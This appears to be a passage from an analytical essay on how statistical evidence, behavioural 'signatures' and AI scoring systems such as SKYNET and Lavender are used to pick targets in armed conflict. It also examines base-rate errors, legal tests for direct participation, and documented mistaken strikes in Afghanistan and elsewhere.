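Before the program runs, the odds that a given inhabitant is a fighter are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives 90 to 999, which is the 8% in the table. For 90% confidence, the odds must be 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9 × 999, or nearly 9,000. Very few things that people do in public are 9,000 times as common among fighters as among everyone else, and digging beside a road at night isn't one of them in a country where farmers irrigate at night.

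The ratio needed falls quickly when there is a good reason to look at a small group. Suppose an informant has named a stretch of road, and one in five of the people who dig there after dark is laying a bomb. The odds start at 1 to 4, so a ratio of 36 is enough to reach a 90% probability. Soldiers who trace gunfire to a house with four people in it may need an even lower ratio. The same film can therefore justify an attack in one place and not in another, and a program that searches a whole population has a much harder task than a patrol that knows where the gunfire is coming from.

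Proving that a program is good enough is also difficult. If testers run it on 3,000 confirmed civilians and it flags none of them, they can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. For the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 with no false alarms. The civilians would also have to resemble those in the war zone, and somebody would have to confirm that they were civilians, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

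### Clues that come together

An analyst might hope to reach a likelihood ratio of 9,000 by combining weaker clues. Suppose 40% of fighters and 2% of civilians often travel at night, and the same percentages apply to switching off phones for long periods and to changing SIM cards frequently. Each clue then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Together, the three seem to give a ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and a probability of about 89% that anyone who shows all three is a fighter.

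That multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. For example, a civilian who travels at night must be no more likely than other civilians to switch off his phone. But smugglers do all three things, and for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of civilians are smugglers who show all three signs, and that 30% of fighters show all three. The ratio for the combination is then 30% divided by 1%, which is 30 rather than 8,000. The search would find 300 fighters and 9,990 smugglers, so a person on the list would have about a 3% chance of being a fighter.

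Examining each clue separately doesn't reveal the error. An analyst has to ask what else could cause all the clues at once, and count how often the whole combination occurs among civilians. People can make the same mistake just as easily without a computer. Three reports that a man is an insurgent may sound conclusive even when they all came from one neighbour who had quarrelled with him over land.

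### SKYNET

The best-known real example comes from US National Security Agency (NSA) documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in May 2015. They describe SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers, who carried messages by hand so that the group's leaders could stay off the phone. It used metadata (where a phone had been and which numbers it had contacted) without the content of the calls. The habits it treated as suspicious included frequently changing SIM cards or handsets and keeping the phone switched off for long periods.

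Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup examined the slides for Ars Technica in February 2016. The NSA had tested the program on seven known couriers and a random sample of 100,000 phones, training it on six of the couriers and checking whether it could pick out the seventh. When the program was set to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones, or 0.008% with additional training data.

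The slides also refer to a much larger set of about 55 million phones, the number whose records the program could score. Pakistan's population was more than three times that number. If the program scored all 55 million phones, it would wrongly flag 99,000 at a false alarm rate of 0.18%, and 4,400 at a rate of 0.008%.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, probably an overestimate, the better version would have flagged 500 of them along with the 4,400 others, so about one flagged phone in ten would have belonged to a courier. With 100 couriers, it would have been about one in ninety. The likelihood ratio was 6,250, far higher than a soldier could get from watching a man dig, but 90% confidence would have required a ratio of about 495,000, even with 1,000 couriers.

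These error rates may be too low. A rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones in 100,000, and the rate of missed couriers is based on seven people. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has worked on human rights investigations, told Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model properly. The seven couriers the NSA had already found may also have behaved differently from those it had not found.

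One slide shows how a wrong result could look convincing. A phone with one of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work took him to cities and people that a courier might also visit. As with the smugglers, one innocent occupation explained many suspicious signs, so more metadata from his phone might have raised his score further without making him any more likely to be a courier.

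The slides do not establish that SKYNET was killing thousands of innocent people, as the headline on Grothoff and Porup's article suggested it might be. They describe a search for couriers, and a list in which nine names in ten are wrong can still help an analyst decide whom to investigate. Martin Robbins made this objection in the *Guardian* a few days after the article appeared. Zaidan sued the American government in 2017, but a federal judge dismissed his claims the next year because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a list of people to be killed. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark confirms that such records played a part in strikes, but it does not connect SKYNET to any of them.

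### Can a statistic about a group justify killing one person?

Suppose the base rate were high instead. An army knows that a camp holds 90 fighters and 10 captives forced to work there, all men and all dressed alike. A sniper sees a man walk out of the gate and knows nothing else about him, so the chance that he is a fighter is 90%. At another camp, a second sniper has no idea how many fighters live there, but a scout whose reports are right nine times out of ten says that the man at the gate was firing at a patrol an hour ago and still has his rifle. Suppose this report also makes it 90% likely that the man is a fighter. Many people would think the second sniper has a better case for shooting, although both run the same risk of killing a captive.

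Legal philosophers know the puzzle from criminal trials. In an example Charles Nesson published in 1979, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while one takes no part, and nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but few lawyers would convict any of them on that basis. Yet courts convict people on eyewitness evidence that is less reliable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), attributed the difference to causation. The scout's report exists because of something the man did, whereas the proportion of fighters in the camp has no such connection with him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), focused on whether the evidence would have been different if the conclusion were false. If the man were a captive, the scout would probably not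 have reported a rifle, but the sniper's figure of 90% would have been the same. They doubted that this sensitivity mattered for its own sake and argued that it mattered because of incentives. If courts convicted people on group statistics, an individual could not lower the risk of conviction by obeying the law.

Their argument about incentives applies with some force to war. If soldiers shoot men because most men in a valley are insurgents, a villager gains nothing by staying out of the insurgency, and may be safer if he joins and gets a gun. Schmitt hopes that a broad definition of direct participation will keep civilians away from the fighting, but it won't if staying away makes no difference to whom soldiers shoot.

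Frederick Schauer argued against the distinction between statistical and individual evidence in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He held that all evidence rests on generalisations, which are just harder to see in "individual" evidence. People trust the scout because scouts like him have usually been right, which is a statistic about a group of reports. If both snipers face the same chance of killing a captive, preferring one kind of evidence protects nobody, and could even get people killed if it led soldiers to trust a weak eyewitness over strong statistics.

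War also differs from a trial in ways that support Schauer's side. A court can acquit and leave the prisoners in their cells, but a sniper who waits may let a fighter reach the road. An attack is not a punishment, and the law of war has never required that the person attacked deserve it. The rule of proportionality might also permit the army to bomb the whole camp knowing that ten captives would die. It seems strange that this could be lawful while shooting the same hundred men one at a time, with the same result, would be wrong.

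The usual answer is that the commander aims the bomb at 90 fighters who are certainly there and must weigh the captives' deaths as a side effect. The sniper aims at one man without being certain that he is a fighter. This distinction matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that deliberately killing an innocent person is worse than killing one as a side effect, but not at all to someone who counts only the number of deaths.

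Current law leans towards requiring evidence about the individual, but it does not settle the dispute. The American manual prohibits targeting a man merely because of his age and sex, and it makes no exception for places where most such men are fighters. It also allows commanders to consider age and sex alongside other information, so group statistics may help justify an attack but are not enough on their own.

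Behavioural evidence falls between the two snipers' cases. A man's night journeys are his own actions, so they meet Thomson's demand for a causal connection better than the number of fighters in a camp does. But inferring that he is a fighter depends on what other people with similar journeys turned out to be, and a smuggler or a reporter would have produced the same record. By the test of Enoch and colleagues, the evidence is good only to the extent that it would have been different if he had been one of them. A likelihood ratio that compares fighters with all civilians can hide this weakness, because most civilians stay at home at night and were never likely to be mistaken for fighters.

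## What happened when unidentified people were attacked for how they behaved?

For several years the United States killed people in Pakistan and Yemen without knowing who they were, because their behaviour fitted a pattern that analysts associated with fighters. These attacks are called signature strikes, after the intelligence "signatures" that analysts looked for. Lawyers and officials call an attack on a known person a "personality strike", such as the one that killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011.

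### From names to patterns

Until early 2008 American forces had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before attacking him in Pakistan's tribal areas. President George W. Bush then relaxed the rule. Citing the *New York Times*, the geographer Derek Gregory writes on his blog Geographical Imaginations that operators could now strike a convoy if it looked like one carrying fleeing Qaeda or Taliban leaders and they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Barack Obama objected when the CIA's deputy director first described the practice to him, but he let it continue in Pakistan and allowed it in Yemen from April 2012.

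For a signature strike, analysts watched unidentified people on a screen and compared their movements, companions and vehicles with a pattern, rather than searching for a named man as they did for a personality strike. They often watched for a long time and used software to trace journeys and contacts. The government never published the patterns. According to ProPublica, anonymous officials gave only vague examples, such as training camps and certain kinds of convoy.

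Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, believes that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. His summary on Opinio Juris, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, relies on two figures. Reuters reported in 2010 that drones had killed about 500 militants since 2008, and that only about 40 of them (8%) were important enough for the United States to have known their names beforehand. In 2011 an American official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Both figures count people, not attacks, and a missile aimed at one known man may also kill unidentified companions. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the United States often killed people it could not name than that most of its strikes were signature strikes.

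Officials counted the dead in a way that made mistakes hard to detect. They counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012). Officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). In 2005, some of the ICRC's experts had used almost the same phrase to describe an assumption that does not permit soldiers to kill.

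The rule governed how deaths were counted, not who could be targeted, and a footnote in Obama's 2013 policy later contradicted it. But under such a rule, a farmer killed by mistake would usually be recorded as a militant, so a signature that matched farmers would appear to work well.

### Heller's test

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, examined whether these strikes were lawful and argued that a state attacking people abroad needs two separate justifications. Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may justify using force on another country's territory, but not killing a particular person there. The killing must also comply with international humanitarian law if it is part of an armed conflict, or with human rights law if it is not.

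In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller separated two questions under IHL: whether the behaviour, if it took place, would make a person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that this person was behaving that way. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

Heller knew of at least 14 signatures and thought two could justify an attack: transporting weapons and being in a known al-Qaeda compound. In his view, merely carrying a gun is not enough, because nearly all men in Yemen are armed, and a compound with mainly civilian uses is a target only while someone is using it for military purposes.

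He rejected three signatures outright:

- being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity
- consorting with known militants
- travelling with other armed men in trucks through an area under al-Qaeda control.

Each could describe a fighter, but it could also describe a villager, a fighter's brother or a group of tribesmen protecting themselves.

Heller thought that whether "facilitating" terrorism made someone a permissible target depended on what the government meant by it. Guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or supplying ammunition during fighting would qualify, but recruitment, propaganda, financing and providing food or lodging would not. The ICRC's guidance draws a similar line between a driver who brings shells to a trench and one who brings bread.

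Heller's categories are hard to tell apart on a screen, and even the stronger of his signatures require information that the observed behaviour does not supply. A truck full of armed men is also transporting weapons, so an analyst would have to know whether the guns belong to the passengers or are being delivered to fighters. Under Melzer's causation test, a civilian's delivery must also be part of a specific operation, so the analyst would need to know where the truck was going.

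Heller doubted that the United States usually had such information. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group takes prolonged tracking, intercepted communications and informants, and he thought analysts were unlikely to use those resources on the low- and middle-ranking men whom most signature strikes killed. He also thought intercepts and informants were scarce in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen. The SKYNET slides, which appeared two years later, weaken his point about intercepts, since the NSA evidently held many Pakistani phone records, but they support his wider argument because those records still made a journalist look like a courier.

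### The American defence and the replies to Heller

The Obama administration defended its drone strikes in general terms. In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and that its targeting complied with the law of war. On this view, the law of war governed all the strikes, including those far from Afghanistan. If Heller was right that human rights law governed some of them, most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits would have been unlawful where human rights law applied. Because the government classified both the signatures and the evidence, outsiders could not check its claim about any particular attack.

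One reader of Heller's draft on Opinio Juris objected to his view that, under human rights law, a single bystander's death makes a strike unlawful. The reader wrote that police operations sometimes cause accidental deaths and that a good-faith mistake is not necessarily an unlawful killing. Another reader, the law professor Lesley Wexler, asked whether the United States accepted the articles of Additional Protocol I that Heller relied on. This mattered because he doubted that American evidence was strong enough to overcome the presumption of civilian status, and the Defense Department's manual rejected that presumption until 2023.

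Gregory replied that Heller's examples came mostly from CIA strikes in Pakistan, about which little was known, and that the military's strikes in Afghanistan offered better evidence. The Afghan strikes also show that an attack on a named man can depend on signatures. On 2 September 2010 NATO's force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official in Takhar province. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, who was working on a parliamentary candidate's election campaign. Nine other campaign workers died with him. Special forces had concentrated on phone use and networks of contacts. Someone told Clark, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones." NATO's force continued to insist that it had killed the right man.

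The family of Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, who died in Yemen in 2012, alleged in American courts that the two were bystanders in a signature strike. The appeal ruling published by FindLaw records that Yemen's government ordered a payment of about $55,000 to the families. A Yemeni security official later offered $100,000 and at first said that it came from the United States, but he withdrew that statement when a relative asked for it in writing. In 2017 the court dismissed the case as a political question that judges could not decide, so it never examined what the operators had seen.

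### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Official investigations of two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan described the reasoning behind the attacks. The military carried out both strikes, but the people who approved them had to interpret the behaviour of strangers on a screen, as in the CIA's operations in Pakistan.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed an American special forces team near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. Thirty Afghan police officers and 20 Afghan soldiers came with the team, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). They had come to search for a bomb factory. While they waited for daylight, they received intelligence that insurgents were going to attack them. A Predator drone then found two SUVs driving south towards them, and a pickup truck later joined the SUVs.

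The Predator's crew, at a base in Nevada, watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts in Florida studied the same video and sent their assessments to the crew, which passed information to the soldiers in Afghanistan. The analysts had no direct link to those soldiers. The table lists what the Americans saw and how they interpreted it, with the likely innocent explanations.

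| What they saw | What they took it to mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles travelling together | A Taliban convoy | Civilians travelling by the same road |
| Cylindrical objects | Rifles | Belongings on a long journey |
| Adolescents | Men of military age | Teenagers travelling with adults |
| Passengers stopping to pray | A sign of the Taliban | Ordinary Muslim prayer |
| Vehicles turning away, to about 12 km from the soldiers | An attempt to outflank them | The travellers were going somewhere else |

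The crew could infer almost nothing from the praying, since Afghan civilians pray as readily as insurgents do. One crew member nevertheless said of the Taliban, "seriously, that's what they do". The vehicles' change of direction should have counted as evidence that they were not going to attack the soldiers. But Stars and Stripes reports that the special forces thought the convoy was trying to get round their flank, a belief that made almost any route look threatening.

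The clearest contrary evidence was the presence of children. The analysts reported them to the Predator crew, but CNA found that the troops on the ground did not know about them when they decided to attack. The Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles contained civilians. In a passage quoted by CTV News, he also wrote that the command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles "were not a hostile threat".

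Two helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at people on foot. The pilots stopped when they saw survivors in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. The attack killed at least 23 people and wounded more than a dozen. Investigators concluded that coalition forces had mistaken more than 30 civilians for insurgents, according to an official release carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The US reprimanded officers and paid the wounded and the families of the dead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

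### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed scores of Afghans and 13 American troops. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how, three days after the bombing, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and began to follow it.

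The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker for a charity based in California. As many as six Reaper drones tracked his car for eight hours. He picked up a laptop bag, which helped make him a suspect, according to The Intercept (2021), although office workers carry such bags every day. Common Dreams reports that analysts mistook his water containers for explosives. His white Corolla also counted against him, although Corollas were common on Afghan roads. A Hellfire missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children.

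A known enemy compound is one of the two signatures that Heller accepts. In Kabul, analysts only believed they knew what the building was, and that belief shaped how they interpreted the rest of the day. Romo (2021) reports that American forces had collected more than 60 pieces of intelligence. These pointed to an imminent attack but did not show that Ahmadi was the attacker. Even if all of them were accurate, analysts could not have used them to determine which white Corolla to follow.

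Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike with a team that interviewed 29 people. He blamed execution errors together with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new facts as support for what one already believes. One error was the failure to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

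In Uruzgan, people noticed the children, but their report did not reach the soldiers. The failure in Kabul came at an earlier stage, because nobody had the job of looking for evidence in Ahmadi's favour. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that the military had a process for studying a suspect's movements but none for finding places that might show he was harmless. An office address or an aid group's staff list could have shown that Ahmadi was harmless, but more video of the car probably could not have.

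US Central Command also took the explosion as confirmation, saying that large secondary blasts showed the car had contained a substantial amount of explosives. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had investigated the deaths.

Said found no violation of the law of war. That does not rule out a serious failure of judgement, since an honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes, because this case was very unusual, with little time to decide and a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the problems were confined to this strike. The Uruzgan case supports that doubt, because there too a warning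 of an attack led people watching from a distance to mistake ordinary acts for preparations.

### How often soldiers attack the wrong people

Larry Lewis of CNA, writing with Ilachinski, reports that he and his colleagues have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They reconstructed incidents from military records, adding information from journalists and civil society groups when they could.

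Lewis and Ilachinski found that in about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan, the forces had misidentified the target itself. Commanders had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. The 2018 CNA paper gives roughly the same share for casualties instead of incidents. The two measures can differ, because one air strike can kill dozens of people while a shooting at a checkpoint may kill one. Both are shares of the civilian harm US forces caused in Afghanistan, not of all US attacks there.

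Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish misperception, in which observers mistake a civilian's appearance or behaviour for a threat, from misassociation, in which they attach information about a real target to the wrong person. Uruzgan was mainly a misperception. Takhar was a misassociation, because the military confused two men. The Kabul strike involved both errors, because analysts applied a warning about one Corolla to a different one and then mistook water containers for explosives.

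On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks near a place from which insurgents had attacked them. The soldiers had come under attack every day of the previous week. None of the four people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The American attack killed one girl and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass in them.

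More time can prevent such mistakes, particularly if observers use it to test their first impression. In another case Lewis and Ilachinski describe, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the two people were children.

Soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq also misread drivers' behaviour. Shootings at checkpoints and from convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Some drivers did not notice a soldier waving in the dust, and others took a green warning laser as a signal to proceed, so a driver who kept moving might have been trying to obey. Clear signs and rumble strips reduced the number of innocent drivers who failed to stop, which made failing to stop stronger evidence of a threat.

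In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% in the first year after commanders changed their rules in response to this research, and it kept falling. Changes in the fighting could explain some of the reduction, but harm per operation also fell where researchers could measure it.

The CNA estimate may understate misidentification because researchers can classify a death as a mistake only if someone has established that the person killed was a civilian. A bystander killed near a senior commander may attract attention, but a lone farmer whom soldiers recorded as an insurgent may never enter the sample.

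### The boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, and later extended the campaign to the Pacific. They had disclosed 73 attacks by 30 November 2026, when they killed six people in the Caribbean. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that US Southern Command gave no names or nationalities for the dead. The command called them "narco-terrorists" and said the boat had been on established smuggling routes and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in trafficking. A strike on 5 December killed two more people, bringing the toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

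Like many signature strikes, these attacks on boats rely on inferring the status of unknown people from what they appear to be doing. Much of the published justification is about the boat rather than the people aboard. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. The officials said they needed only to show a connection to a group on a secret list of "designated terrorist organizations", or to an affiliate.

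Jacobs said the connection could be "as much as three hops away", as quoted in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. In network analysis, a hop is one link between people, such as a phone call. Someone three hops from a gang member may be an acquaintance of an acquaintance of an acquaintance. If everyone had 50 contacts and none of them overlapped, about 120,000 people would be exactly three hops from a single gang member. A connection that distant proves very little by itself, though the officials may have required other evidence.

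The first attack killed 11 people, far more than any other strike on a single boat. A smuggler has little reason to fill a boat with passengers instead of cargo, and lawmakers asked why so many were aboard. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer told Congress some of them may have been victims of human trafficking. The officer's suggestion is not proof, but it offers an innocent explanation for the unusual number of people. The boat had turned back towards Venezuela after those aboard noticed an aircraft that looked civilian. After an early briefing, Democratic senator Jack Reed said officials had offered "no positive identification" of the crew as members of any cartel (Bertrand and Cohen, *Senior Democrat says Pentagon didn’t present conclusive evidence*).

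Two men survived the first strike and clung to the capsized boat until another strike killed them. Defence officials had argued that the men remained lawful targets partly because they seemed to be radioing for help that might have let them continue smuggling the drugs. Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky report that the commander of the operation later told lawmakers the men did not appear to have had a radio or other communications device. Even a real call for help would have been ambiguous, since shipwrecked people have an innocent reason to make one.

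These questions about identification assume that the law of war applies. The Trump administration says it is at war with the groups on its list. Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the killings are "just murder". Grisales (2025) reports in *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* that most legal analysts agree the strikes are unlawful, partly because Congress did not authorise them. Without an armed conflict, the people aboard are at most criminal suspects. Officers may try to arrest them but may not kill them merely for smuggling, even if they identify everyone correctly.

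Even if there is a war, the administration would have to show that the crew were fighters or members of an armed group at war with the United States. A cocaine shipment may pay for an armed group's weapons, but financing is indirect participation under the ICRC's test and an unlawful basis for a strike under Heller's distinction. A fast boat on a smuggling route is evidence of smuggling, perhaps very good evidence, but it does not show that the man steering it is a fighter.

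## How do AI systems turn behaviour into a target label?

In a signature strike, analysts chose a pattern of behaviour and compared unidentified people with it. A program can make the same comparison for millions of people, and with machine learning it can also work out the pattern from examples. It gives each person a label such as "suspected member", or a score that ranks them by how suspicious they seem. No instrument can measure legal status, so the program uses phone calls, journeys and similar behaviour as proxies.

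### From a phone signal to a strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, illustrates the process with a fictional story about a man called Christo. Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story. An army is watching a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Christo's phone enters the area and sends a text. Software intercepts the text and translates it as including the words "launching soon". The software matches the SIM card to his name and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the cut-off for classifying someone as a member of the enemy force. The score is based on his social media posts and contacts, his calls to enemy soldiers and his trips past an enemy base.

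An analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence. She can't read the dialect of the original message, and the translator is away. She confirms the score without looking at the whole file. A drone films four people loading boxes into trucks, and software uses their size and gait to classify them as men of military age. The analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

At every stage, somebody has let a proxy answer a legal question.

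| Stage | Proxy | Legal question it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Phone signals, camera pixels | Whose conduct is this? |
| Tracking | The same phone or shape in successive records | Is the person under attack the one the evidence concerns? |
| Features | Calls, contacts, journeys, changes of phone | Did this person's acts harm one side in support of the other? |
| Training labels | People whom analysts have already listed as members | Who has a continuous combat function or is taking a direct part in hostilities? |
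| Score | Resemblance to the people on that list | How strong is the evidence against this person? |
| Threshold | A cut-off that officers choose | Is the remaining doubt small enough to permit an attack? |
| Human review | Whatever a reviewer can check in the time allowed | Has the attacker done everything feasible to verify the target? |
| Strike | The phone's latest location | Is this person a lawful target now? |

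An error at any stage can be fatal even if the others go well. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the program may have scored the fighter correctly, but the missile will still kill the brother.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects armed forces to define in advance which kinds of behaviour count as direct participation in hostilities, much as they did for signature strikes. He thinks observers can establish threshold of harm and direct causation objectively, but belligerent nexus is difficult because it depends on perceived intent. He also expects preset levels of statistical certainty to replace the reasonable commander standard. One advantage might be that states would have to spell out how they apply vague rules.

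Developers would have to define direct participation in hostilities only if somebody wrote the rules down. A program that learns from examples contains no such definition, so its developers can finish it without deciding whether the driver of an ammunition truck counts. A camera may not capture enough to apply even Vestner's two observable criteria, since it may show a man handing over a crate but not what is inside.

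### What is known about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli program that, by most accounts, scored the people of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an April investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to generate targets spoke to him anonymously.

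The officers said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Less is known about its inputs than many accounts suggest. The inputs usually cited are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These examples come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The officers told Abraham that the program sometimes flagged people whose communications resembled a militant's, including police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. It also flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

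At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a marked person came home.

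The officers' accounts aren't entirely consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped because the army wanted to save bombs, but the approval to rely on the lists came about two weeks into the war. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the program marked at one setting, not the number attacked.

The IDF, Israel's military, told the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It added that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

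The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with earlier statements by Israeli officers. In a lecture in February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The statement about independent examination and the officers' accounts could both be true, because the IDF was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI, a British defence research institute, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

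In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had stored vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This supports the officers' account of surveillance but not their account of scoring. A year later, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, presented a legal and technical analysis which concluded that Lavender violates IHL. In December 2026 Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on a campaigning website, reported that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel had spoken about automated targeting for a documentary, *NAZA*, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments. So many witnesses make it harder to dismiss the original six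 as a disgruntled few, but their testimony can't replace the scores, thresholds and review records, which only the army holds.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This might happen because a lawyer who reviews a single file sees a named man, a high score and an approved threshold, and has no particular reason to object. Only someone who looks at all the files together would see a 10% error rate.

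### Why the labels are the weak point

To teach a program to recognise trucks, developers show it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the trucks, and anyone can check the marks by looking. But no sensor records direct participation in hostilities or membership of an armed group, so developers have to rely on earlier judgements, such as an intelligence agency's list of known militants. The program then learns what kind of person the agency has put on its list.

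The tool in the Unit 8200 lecture used positive unlabelled learning. Its developers start with people they believe to be militants (the positives) and a much larger group they have not judged either way (the unlabelled). The program looks for features that distinguish the first group from the second, then searches the second group for people who share those features. Human Rights Watch says that this relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". The method is respectable in computer science, but it depends on an assumption that wartime intelligence is unlikely to meet.

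Let x stand for a person's features, y = 1 mean that the person really is a militant, and s = 1 mean that the person is on the list. If the list contains no civilians, then

P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) × P(y = 1 | x)

The program can estimate the chance that someone with these features is on the list, but the army wants the chance that he is a militant. The first equals the second multiplied by the chance that the agency would already have found a militant like him. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 that if this third chance is the same for all militants, dividing the program's estimate by it gives the chance that he is a militant.

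Suppose an agency has found half of the militants who often phone commanders, but only 5% of those who rarely do. A shopkeeper who often phones commanders, because they are his customers, has a 10% chance of being a militant. His score is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. A man who hardly uses his phone has a 40% chance, but his score is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. The program ranks the shopkeeper higher, although he is only a quarter as likely to be a militant.

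Lavender may well have had this problem. B. told Abraham that the army didn't know who the junior operatives were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. The known militants in the training data were therefore probably not typical of the junior men the army wanted to find.

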